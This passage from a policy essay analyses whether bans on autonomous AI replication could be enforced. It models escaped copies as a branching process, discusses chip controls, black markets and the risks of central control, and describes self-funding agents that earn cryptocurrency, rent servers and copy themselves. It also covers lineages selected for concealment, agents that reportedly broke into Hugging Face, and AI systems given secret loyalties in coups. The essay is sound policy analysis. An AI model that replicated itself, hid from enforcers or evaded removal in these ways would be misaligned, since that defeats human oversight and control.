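1 − s = e^(−Rs).

| R | One escape survives | At least one of ten survives | Average number of copies ever made, counting the first |
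|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | Never | 2 |
| 0.9 | Never | Never | 10 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 86% | No limit |
| 1.2 | 31% | 98% | No limit |
| 1.5 | 58% | Over 99.9% | No limit |

The claim that one failure is enough is therefore roughly true when R is above 1. When R is 1.2, a single escape fails more often than not, but ten escapes will almost certainly produce a permanent population. If the time before removal varies widely, the chance that a single escape survives falls to about 17 percent, but the chance that at least one of ten survives is still 84 percent.

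Enforcement doesn't have to prevent every escape, as long as it keeps R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, below 1. A thousand escapes at R = 0.9 would produce about 10,000 copies in total, which could do a lot of damage before dying out. Suppose a copy replicates once every ten days. R is 1.2 if defenders take twelve days to remove it, but if they take eight days, R is 0.8 and every lineage dies out.

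Many separate defenders can lower R without taking orders from anyone. If an escaped system would make three copies in a world with no defences, blocking a little over two thirds of its attempts is enough to stop the spread, just as vaccinating enough people ends an epidemic without protecting everyone. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, and owners could repair the weaknesses in their own machines. Such a defence should appeal to decentralists, but it also weakens their claim that limits on replication are unachievable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who favour a halt to frontier development, doubt that defence would be quick enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they expect a period in which AI systems can attack important infrastructure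 that nobody has yet secured. Epoch AI's entries for October 2026 support this concern, since GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each.

Selection makes a ban harder to enforce because R can rise as a lineage evolves. Suppose R is 0.9, but one new copy in a hundred is a variant with an R of 1.2. A single escape then has a little over a 2 percent chance of leaving a permanent population, and a hundred escapes have about a 91 percent chance. If enforcement held the original R to 0.5, a hundred escapes would have about a 27 percent chance, because the lineages would make fewer copies in which the variant could appear. Müller and colleagues demand perfect control because of this danger, but the arithmetic supports a weaker requirement, that enforcement keep R well below 1 and escapes rare.

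### When copies work together

The branching model assumes that each copy succeeds or fails on its own. But in July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used a message board to share what they had discovered. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) works out what happens to a population of agents when this kind of help makes them more likely to add new agents.

In their model, agents try to add to their number in repeated rounds. An attempt succeeds with probability p, a success adds κ new agents for every existing one, and a fraction μ of the agents disappears in each round. The population grows when κp is greater than μ, which is the same as R = κp/μ being above 1. If the agents work separately, p doesn't depend on how many there are, and neither does the outcome. If they pool their work, Crawley and Tanaka assume that N agents succeed with probability

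p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents and β measures how much they gain from working together.

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 percent of the time, while the population needs 20 percent to replace its losses. R is then 0.5 and the population shrinks. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population removes about 2.4 percent of the remaining chance of failure. Above about 463 agents, these small gains add up to enough for the population to grow, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

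In this model, the size of an escape matters more than the number of escapes. Ten escapes of 20 agents each could all die out, while one escape of 1,000 cooperating agents grows. A safety test on a few agents could also miss the danger completely. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cyber tasks only cover groups of up to 16.

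They do not claim that any current population is near such a threshold, and it would be hard to tell, because the threshold depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for the task of adding agents. In their example, doubling β would lower the threshold from 463 agents to about 86, and halving it would raise the threshold to about 13,000. The model also assumes that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one and doesn't run short of machines. Both assumptions probably make growth look easier than it would be.

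Better enforcement also has a large effect. If defenders removed agents 50% faster, the threshold in the example would rise from 463 to about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, and measure how the agents' abilities grow with their number before adding more. Only organizations with a lot of computing power can run thousands of capable agents together, so enforcing such a rule would mean policing far fewer people than enforcing a ban on copying.

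### Controlling the chips

Advocates of limits on AI reject the claim that such limits are unachievable, arguing that governments can control AI through its hardware. Nvidia designs many of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies key machines for making them. Scher estimates that about three factories produce the central component of all AI chips, although he calls this speculative (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025). Inspectors could track every chip that leaves these factories. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because one Nvidia H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, and a centre with 50,000 uses as much as a town.

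There are detailed proposals for enforcing such a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Coalition members would pressure countries that refused to join, beginning with export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt a forbidden project directly.

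The agreement overcomes much of the unachievability argument as it applies to training, because even if many people want to train a frontier model, few could gather enough chips without anyone noticing. Its weak point is that the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, historically by a factor of three a year according to Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations to train today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. A single discovery can also cause a large drop. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

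Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. They concede that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers. *Why a research ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly concedes that if people could train powerful AI at home, measures against superintelligence "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly".

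A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, and Scher calls its verification a "big question mark". Inspectors could interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, and he thinks the number of people to watch is manageable, perhaps 100,000 including those at hardware companies. According to *Why a research ban?*, making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people, and police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. That figure is a guess, but if it is right, about 100 of Scher's 100,000 people would be undeterred, or tens of thousands if the world's tens of millions of software engineers could contribute. Watching researchers works only while people do most of the research. Once AI systems do it, Scher says, inspectors will have to find out who is running those systems and for what purpose.

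The agreement has a more basic gap as a ban on replication, because it limits training but leaves people free to run existing models. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both took more than 10^24 operations to train, so the agreement would forbid training similar models, but anyone could still use and copy the published versions. Kimi K2 could fit on thirteen H100s, which is below the agreement's limit of 16. Scher and colleagues deliberately left existing models available because they wanted to preserve the benefits of current AI and thought these models were safe enough to run. They accept that if a model could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures.

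Chip controls might still lower R, since an escaped system would have fewer places to run if the largest chip clusters were inspected. They would do little against systems small enough to run on machines people already own. A shortage of legal chips would also encourage smuggling.

### The nuclear comparison

Advocates of limits often cite nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can contain a dangerous technology. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* points to more than eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban by force. The strength of the analogy depends on whether it is applied to training new models or to running copies of old ones.

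| | Building nuclear weapons | Training a frontier model | Running a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Nine states have them | A small number of companies, some with state support | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Thousands of specialized chips | One gaming card for small models, about a dozen AI chips for the largest |
| What inspectors can look for | Reactors and enrichment plants | Large buildings that use as much power as a town | Ordinary computers that may be doing something else |
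| Cost of another copy | Much less than the first bomb, but each one needs its own uranium or plutonium | Very small once training has finished | Very small |

AI training resembles building nuclear bombs in the ways that matter most for inspection, because it involves few actors and a physical input that is hard to produce in secret. Scher lists three differences that make training harder to control: private companies build most AI, the most useful systems are also the most dangerous, and governments don't yet agree that the danger is serious. He thinks a fourth difference makes it easier. A nuclear bomb gives a state an advantage over its enemies, but a state that built a misaligned superintelligence would destroy itself along with everyone else, so it has no reason to cheat. This would deter only governments that believe it, and it wouldn't deter a firm that lets a profitable agent copy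 itself and expects nothing worse than a fine.

Running a published model is very different from making a bomb, and bombs don't multiply. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, but other countries could still deter it from using them. Nuclear controls have survived failures of this kind, whereas an AI lineage with an R above 1 would continue to spread after the failure that released it. Those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone go further, since they think one project anywhere would be enough. They agree with decentralists that a single failure could defeat the ban, but draw the opposite conclusion, that the world must enforce it more strictly.

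Supporters of a ban can also reject the assumption that it has to last forever. Scher and colleagues want time, possibly decades, to learn how to make AI safe, and they admit that their agreement might not last as long as it needs to. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare several strategies for governing AI and label the one they favour, an internationally coordinated halt, "Difficult to implement". A limit on training that held for fifteen years and then collapsed would still have achieved much of its purpose. A ban on replication that lasted as long would be similarly useful only if people used the time to strengthen their defences, because a lineage of AI systems that became self-sustaining in the sixteenth year would otherwise be as hard to remove as one that did so in the first.

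## Black markets and other ways a ban could backfire

A ban that nobody can fully enforce may still be worth having if it reduces harm overall, but decentralists often doubt that a ban on AI replication would. They argue that it would restrain careful developers but not criminals, hostile states or reckless hobbyists, so fewer systems would survive, but the survivors would be worse. Much of this argument comes from the economics of prohibition.

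### How a ban changes a market

When a government bans a product, law-abiding sellers leave and supply shrinks. Buyers who still want it compete for what is left, so the price rises and attracts sellers willing to break the law. They must cover the ordinary cost of the product, c, plus the expected cost of punishment, which is the chance of getting caught, π, times the penalty, F. Competition between them pushes the price towards c + πF. If evasion is easy, π is small, so the price hardly moves and the ban achieves little. If evasion is hard, fewer people buy, and more of what they pay goes on bribes and hiding places.

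Banned substances also tend to get stronger as enforcement gets tougher, which Richard Cowan, an American campaigner against drug laws, called the "iron law of prohibition". This happens because much of the cost of an illegal sale comes from avoiding detection, and a bulky product is harder to hide. If hiding a litre of any drink costs $2, hiding a litre of pure alcohol costs $40 when it is sold as beer at 5 percent strength, but only $5 when it is sold as whisky at 40 percent.

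### What happened under Prohibition

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. In a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Mark Thornton calls the ban a failure on every count. He reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and the price of spirits by only 270 percent, and that illegal producers made almost entirely spirits and fortified wine. Deaths from poisoned liquor rose from 1,064 in 1920 to 4,154 in 1925. Towns also lost the licences and local rules that had kept saloons away from schools and churches, because a government can't license a business it has outlawed. Thornton's paper is advocacy, but the prices come from Irving Fisher, a leading economist who supported Prohibition.

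Nobody recorded illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 percent. It was almost the same just after repeal as just before, which suggests that by then the law was reducing drinking very little.

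Later work by one of the same economists is mixed. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may have increased it. He suggested that black-market suppliers could evade taxes and regulations so cheaply that prices didn't rise much, which is hard to reconcile with Fisher's figures. But Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis of the liver by about 10 to 20 percent. The record therefore supports the iron law better than the claim that the ban did no good. It also suggests that a ban may work best in its first few years, before illegal suppliers become skilled.

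### Encryption, where copying was free

An AI model is more like a computer program than like alcohol, so American controls on encryption in the 1990s are a closer comparison than Prohibition. The government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges.

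Companies with more to lose obeyed the export controls on encryption. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit encryption keys and gave most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on computers he had access to. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000, but the weak export settings remained in much software. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make up-to-date browsers use them.

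The controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, because most people use whatever comes with their browser. They did little to stop anyone who looked for it. Prices also didn't rise enough to discourage buyers or reward smugglers, since each new copy of PGP cost nothing. A ban on AI replication would have the same difficulty with published models. The hardware to run them on and a way to pay for it remain scarce, so a black market in AI would mostly sell hosting and payment services.

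### Who would want banned agents

Some demand would come from people who want exactly what the ban forbids. Fraudsters might like an agent that keeps working after the police have arrested its owner, and an intelligence service might want one that nobody can trace to it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that other people would release such agents as an experiment, much as Bitcoin's creators released Bitcoin.

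Other customers might support a banned agent without knowing it. Unlike a buyer of illegal whisky, someone who pays an online freelancer for software may not know that the freelancer is an AI system with no owner. Penalizing buyers would do little to reduce this kind of demand.

Qu and colleagues describe how such an agent could work. It earns money online and receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet, which it controls through a secret key and without a bank account. It spends the money on computing power from companies that accept cryptocurrency. It can support itself if its expected revenue is at least its operating costs:

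E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries.

The last term covers work the AI has to repeat after errors. Once it has a surplus, it can rent another server and install a copy of itself there. The lineage persists if it starts copies faster than people remove them, which is the same threshold as in the branching model of escaped copies.

A ban would make both conditions harder to meet. If most hosts had to identify their customers, the remaining hosts could charge more. Faster removal would also force the lineage to earn enough for more replacements. Qu and colleagues argue that central control over such agents "affects prevalence, not existence". This objection is weaker than it sounds, because most laws aim to make harmful things rarer.

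Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. In a benchmark they cite, AI agents completed about 2.5 percent of the freelance work to a professional standard, although stronger agents have appeared since. They also cite an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A different system reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. Breaking even therefore seems conceivable, but these figures come from different systems, and nobody has shown that one agent can earn and spend at these rates for months.

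### A simulated fleet that pays its own rent

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built software for a much simpler self-funding lineage. Each member is a rented server that shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it uses fixed rules rather than a language model to decide whether to extend its lease, pay for a new server and install a copy of itself there, or send its remaining money to a richer member before its lease runs out.

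Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the fleet only in simulation, using the real server software but replacing the Bitcoin network and the hosting company with replicas on a single workstation. In one run, they gave the first server €10,000 and no further income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, but it ran out of money, and the last server had shut down by day 153. In another run, they paid the servers a steady income, pausing it whenever the fleet grew too large for the workstation. They set this income at ten times the rent, partly because the simulated network lost about half the payments. This fleet lasted all 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The simulation shows that the mechanism works when money is plentiful, but not whether real customers would pay.

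Servers also inherited a "caution" setting, with small random changes, which determined how much money they kept in reserve before reproducing. In the later part of the run, less cautious servers reproduced about 50 percent faster while income was flowing, and they didn't die more often when it stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution. The evidence of a trend is weak, because the first server had a caution setting of 0.5, and on day 450 about 43 percent of living servers were above 0.504 and about 40 percent were below 0.432. The simulation also included nothing that searched for servers to shut them down, so it couldn't test whether enforcement favours servers that hide.

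Storage on the fleet would cost about €241 per terabyte a month, roughly ten times the price of ordinary commercial storage. Dogariu and Pouwelse expect customers only among people whose material other services might take down. If a self-funding fleet costs that much more than its legal rivals, it can survive only where they are absent, and a ban that drives them out could give it a market.

### Selection for concealment

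Enforcing a ban can change which lineages of AI agents grow fastest. Suppose 990 agents operate openly and 10 hide. An open agent leaves an average of 1.3 copies per generation, while a hidden one leaves 1.1 because it spends some of its income on concealment. A ban then removes 40 percent of the open agents' copies and 5 percent of the hidden agents' copies, lowering the averages to 0.78 and 1.045. After 20 generations, about 7 open agents and 24 hidden ones remain. The ban has cut the population from 1,000 to 31, but more than three quarters of the remaining agents are hidden, and the number of hidden agents is still growing.

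Whether the ban backfired depends on what would have happened without it. If the market had room for all the agents, the hidden ones would have grown to about 67, so the ban reduced even their number. But if the market could support only 1,000 agents in total, the open ones would have outcompeted the hidden ones almost to extinction within the same 20 generations. In that case, the ban let the hidden lineage survive by removing its competitors. Antibiotics can similarly leave resistant bacteria without competitors.

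The remedy is to find more of the hidden agents or to let legal agents compete with them. In this example, the hidden lineage dies out if enforcers remove more than about 9 percent of its copies. A narrow ban on autonomous replication would still let companies sell agents that people direct, and these could take most of the honest work that would otherwise support a hidden lineage. A ban on all unlicensed copying would remove many of those competitors, so it is more likely to backfire.

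### Chip smuggling as a live test

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. Court cases and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

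Trade records provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China, some through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

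American prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). They allege that he told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore and had shippers send them on to China. One order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or some $280,000 each. Such servers suit smugglers, as whisky did, because they are valuable for their size. In March, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. He pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

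Punishment has been small by comparison. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling chip technology to China, including $252 million from one case about chipmaking equipment. At around $30,000 per H100, the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $20 billion. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that πF, the expected punishment, has been low.

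This is strong evidence against assuming that export rules stop exports, but weaker evidence about a global treaty, since Chinese buyers don't have to hide the chips from their own government. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, China would be a leading enforcer, so smugglers would have to evade the buyer's government as well as the seller's. But for a ban on replication, even a tiny amount of smuggling matters. One ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate is 66 H100s, enough to run five copies of a model as large as Kimi K2.

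### Whether a pause defeats itself

A pause on frontier training could create similar incentives. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a supporter of a pause describes becoming more doubtful about it after talking with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. Antra expects someone to defect from any restriction on training within three or four years. A secret AI system can make money or plan a political campaign from the first day, whereas a secret nuclear weapon has little everyday use and a state has to reveal it to deter anyone.

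Antra also argues that a pause would change who does AI research. Few people outside the leading companies now look for cheaper ways to train powerful models, because they expect those companies to find them first. If a pause held the leaders back, outsiders would have a chance to catch up and investors would have a reason to fund them. The threat of regulation alone might push computing power into hidden markets. Politicians would find it hard to end a pause once it started, and anyone who foresaw this would have less reason to wait.

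Several people disputed this in the replies. One guessed that governments could track about a hundred times as much computing power as they would miss, and another pointed out that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts. Antra answered that research on better designs needs only megawatts. A commenter replied that companies already pursue such improvements wherever they are profitable, and asked why they would become more profitable once scaling stopped. One plausible answer is that an outsider's discovery is worth more when a richer rival can't immediately copy it and scale it up. But that would more clearly change who makes discoveries than how many are made, and a pause would also take away much of the field's current money and hardware.

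Antra said that a single serious flaw would make a pause unworkable. If a pause has five requirements, each with an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 33 percent. One commenter objected that the chances aren't independent, because a world serious enough to agree to a pause would also be better at catching cheats and using the time well. If the five always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 80 percent. The true figure is presumably somewhere between the two, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

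Part of the disagreement is about values. Antra expects that things will probably go badly even without a pause, but values futures where humans lose power and a diversity of sentient life survives. Antra hopes for a fast transfer of power to benevolent AI systems, or to humans joined with them. One commenter expected disempowered people to die soon afterwards, called that unacceptable, and thought a pause would improve humanity's chances. Someone else preferred even a temporary halt because ten more years of life for everyone is worth having.

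A pause on AI training could also backfire if it ended suddenly, because AI might then advance more abruptly than it would have without a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued through a ten-year pause that covered training but not chip design, developers would end up with sixteen times as much computing power for their money, and they could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. Governments could avoid this by restricting chips as well or by raising the limit on training gradually, but only if they kept control of how the pause ended.

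### Bans that worked despite cheating

Black markets don't always defeat a ban. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1990s, by some estimates, smugglers brought 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year into the United States. But the world had been making about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s, and legal production had almost ended by 2010. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that someone was making a banned CFC again. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell soon after the discovery became public.

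CFC buyers wanted refrigeration and air conditioning, which other chemicals could provide at a modest extra cost. Damage to the ozone layer also depends on the total amount released, so a ban that stopped 98 percent of production prevented most of the harm. Illegal CFCs did no more damage per tonne than legal ones, and they could not reproduce.

Bans on human cloning have faced even less pressure. Many countries have outlawed reproductive cloning of people since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and no one has produced a confirmed human clone. The laws don't deserve all the credit, because few people wanted to clone humans. Dolly took 277 attempts to produce, and people who want children usually have safer ways to have them.

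Compliance with the treaty against chemical weapons has been less complete. The treaty took effect in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining. Most countries gave up little military advantage by signing, because trained troops can protect themselves against gas and conventional weapons are usually more useful.

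### What decides whether a ban reduces harm

These cases differ in how much people want the banned thing, whether something legal can replace it, how easily enforcers can detect it, and whether harm grows with the amount or can come from a single violation.

| Case | Demand | Legal substitutes | Detection | How harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Strong | Poor | Hard for small producers | With the amount and strength |
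| Strong encryption | Strong among some users | Weak versions | Very hard once software is public | One hostile user may be enough |
| CFCs | Strong for cooling, weak for CFCs themselves | Good | Measurable in the air | With the total released |
| Human cloning | Weak | Good for most parents | Hard before a birth | With each case |
| Chemical weapons | Weak for most armies | Conventional weapons | Moderate for factories, hard for small batches | With each attack |
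| AI replication | Uncertain | Agents that people direct | Hard on small machines | One lineage may regrow |

Most customers want the work an agent does and don't need it to copy itself, which favours a ban on autonomous replication. If agents that people direct can do that work as cheaply, demand for banned ones may be as low as demand for human cloning. But illegal copies are hard to detect, as encryption was, and can't be found by measuring the atmosphere.

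Suppose 1,000 rogue agents each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63 percent. A ban that leaves only 100 of them reduces it to about 10 percent. If concealment makes each remaining agent five times as dangerous, the risk is about 39 percent, which is still lower than without the ban. The ban fails to reduce the risk only if the remaining agents become at least about ten times as dangerous, which offsets the tenfold reduction in their number.

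Copying changes this calculation because 100 survivors may multiply. In the earlier example, the 10 hidden agents increased by 4.5 percent per generation under the ban. At that rate, they would reach 1,000, the size of the whole original population, after about 105 generations. If a generation took a week, the ban would have gained about two years.

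## Whether central control is more dangerous than competition

A ban on AI replication that people couldn't evade would need an enforcer who could watch a great deal of computing and stop anyone who refused to comply. Many decentralists fear that enforcer more than they fear competition. Their argument has three premises:

1. Effective limits on AI replication or competition require concentrated power, probably on a world scale.
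2. Whoever holds that power will eventually misuse it, or lose it to someone who will.
3. Advanced AI makes the misuse much harder to reverse than it used to be.

If all three premises are true, limits on competition replace some risk of value erosion with a risk of lock-in under bad rulers. The premises don't establish how large either risk is, so they don't show whether this exchange is bad.

### How much power limits would need

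In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, a 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that limits on AI need concentrated power. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though the true rate could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost $10 in three years. More countries and firms could then afford powerful AI, so a regulator restricting systems of a given power would have to watch more of them every year. The regulator could begin with specialized chips and data centres but would soon need to watch other hardware too. Hanson also sees no clear line between AI and other software, so he thinks an AI agency could end up overseeing most of the world's computing.

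A narrower rule would cover only the most powerful systems of the day and stop covering older ones as newer ones surpassed them. Hanson grants that this might make sense if powerful systems can restrain weaker ones. But if the rule held the leaders back, others would catch up and come under the same rule. Even a regulator that only decided who could build the top systems, and how, would need many countries to obey it. Existing global regulators can do little more than scold or nudge, so Hanson concludes that the regime would in effect require a world government.

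His claim that controls would have to widen is better supported than his claim that they would require a world government. Scher and colleagues also accept that a fixed limit on training would have to tighten, although his own figure describes the cost of using AI, not of training it. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that countries have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government. The Montreal Protocol is a better counterexample, since nearly every country phased out chemicals that ordinary factories could make while keeping its own army and courts.

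The power needed to enforce a rule also depends on how easily inspectors can see a violation. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this example against proposals to limit how fast AI improves itself. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside. Requiring cloud companies to identify large customers would take comparatively modest powers, while controlling every copy and fine-tuned version of a model would take something close to the universal oversight that Hanson fears.

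### How rulers could misuse it

An enforcer with broad powers would know who owned large computers and would decide who could run capable AI. That knowledge and authority would help someone who wanted to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought note that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can leak the plan. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that the plot stays secret is about 0.004 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82 percent.

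Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that survives when an army or ministry deploys it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Central control makes sole access more likely, because an enforcer would probably keep the systems it denied to others.

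A recent American dispute gives decentralists some evidence that democracies can misuse such powers. Anthropic had a contract with the Department of Defense that barred using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. As the former White House adviser Dean Ball recounts in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the department tried to renegotiate these restrictions and Anthropic refused to drop them. The department then cancelled the contract and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which stopped military contractors from using Claude for at least some of their work.

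In June 2026 the government used export controls against another Anthropic model, Claude Fable. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who wants a pause, welcomed this in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* because he thought it proved that the government could stop an AI company, although he also thought that it had acted for bad motives and "like a clown show". Prakash Narayanan, a host of the programme, worried that such selective action was "a little bit of a small tyranny". This gives decentralists a strong example, since a campaigner welcomed the power while conceding that officials had used it badly. Still, the government took both actions under ordinary procurement and trade powers, so leaving AI replication unregulated would not have prevented either.

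These cases don't show that misuse is inevitable, but even a small risk of it can grow large if the power lasts. If, for illustration, bad rulers have a 1 percent chance of taking control each year, the chance is about 14 percent over 15 years and 63 percent over a century. This is a strong reason to prefer temporary powers, if they end on time.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett warns that a pause meant to be temporary might become indefinite. He cites Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which the government first presented as temporary and later extended. He also cites Bostrom's calculation that a delay of over 10 million years might be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Someone who accepts that reasoning will rarely find a good time to end a pause. Hanson thinks the word "pause" is misleading,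 because he sees little reason to expect dramatic gains in the ability to control AI soon, and regulators may keep expressing concern until those gains come.

### Whether anyone could undo it

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan asks why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century didn't last longer. One reason he gives is that Stalin and Mao died, and their successors were less committed and relaxed the system. Another is that people and officials could see that freer countries were richer. He argues that new technology could solve a regime's succession problem by extending the leader's life or screening for loyal personalities, and that a world government would leave no other country to compare it with.

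Caplan guessed that there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and then lasts at least another thousand. His guess drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. These guesses don't measure the effect of a treaty, because in many of the futures with only one country, a totalitarian state has conquered the others. A treaty on AI that left some 200 countries in place would keep most of the protection Caplan wanted.

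AI could make a tyranny last longer than Caplan imagined. If an AI system kept carrying out a ruler's instructions after his death, the regime wouldn't need a successor, and if its police were automated, it wouldn't depend on officers who might lose faith in it. A regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.1 percent, the average would be 1,000 years. But a self-sustaining AI lineage produced by competition might be just as hard to remove. The permanence of tyranny is a reason to avoid it, but it doesn't settle whether tyranny or competition is more dangerous.

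### Rules that serve incumbents

Public choice economists, who study officials and lobbyists as people pursuing their own interests, also criticize regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to four leading AI companies and costs 100 million subscribers $20 each. The subscribers lose twice as much as the companies gain, but each company would spend millions on lobbying for the rule, while few subscribers would write a letter to save $20.

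American airlines are a classic case of regulatory capture. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services, and it approved none. But Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 and later abolished the board. Captured regulation can keep prices high for decades and still be far easier to undo than a tyranny, so examples of capture are poor evidence for the argument about lock-in.

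Hanson adds that agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology and public opinion don't change. He thinks regulation works best when it responds to concrete harms in a stable industry, and badly when it responds to vague fears about a changing one. AI is changing, but the fears about it were less vague by the time he wrote, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

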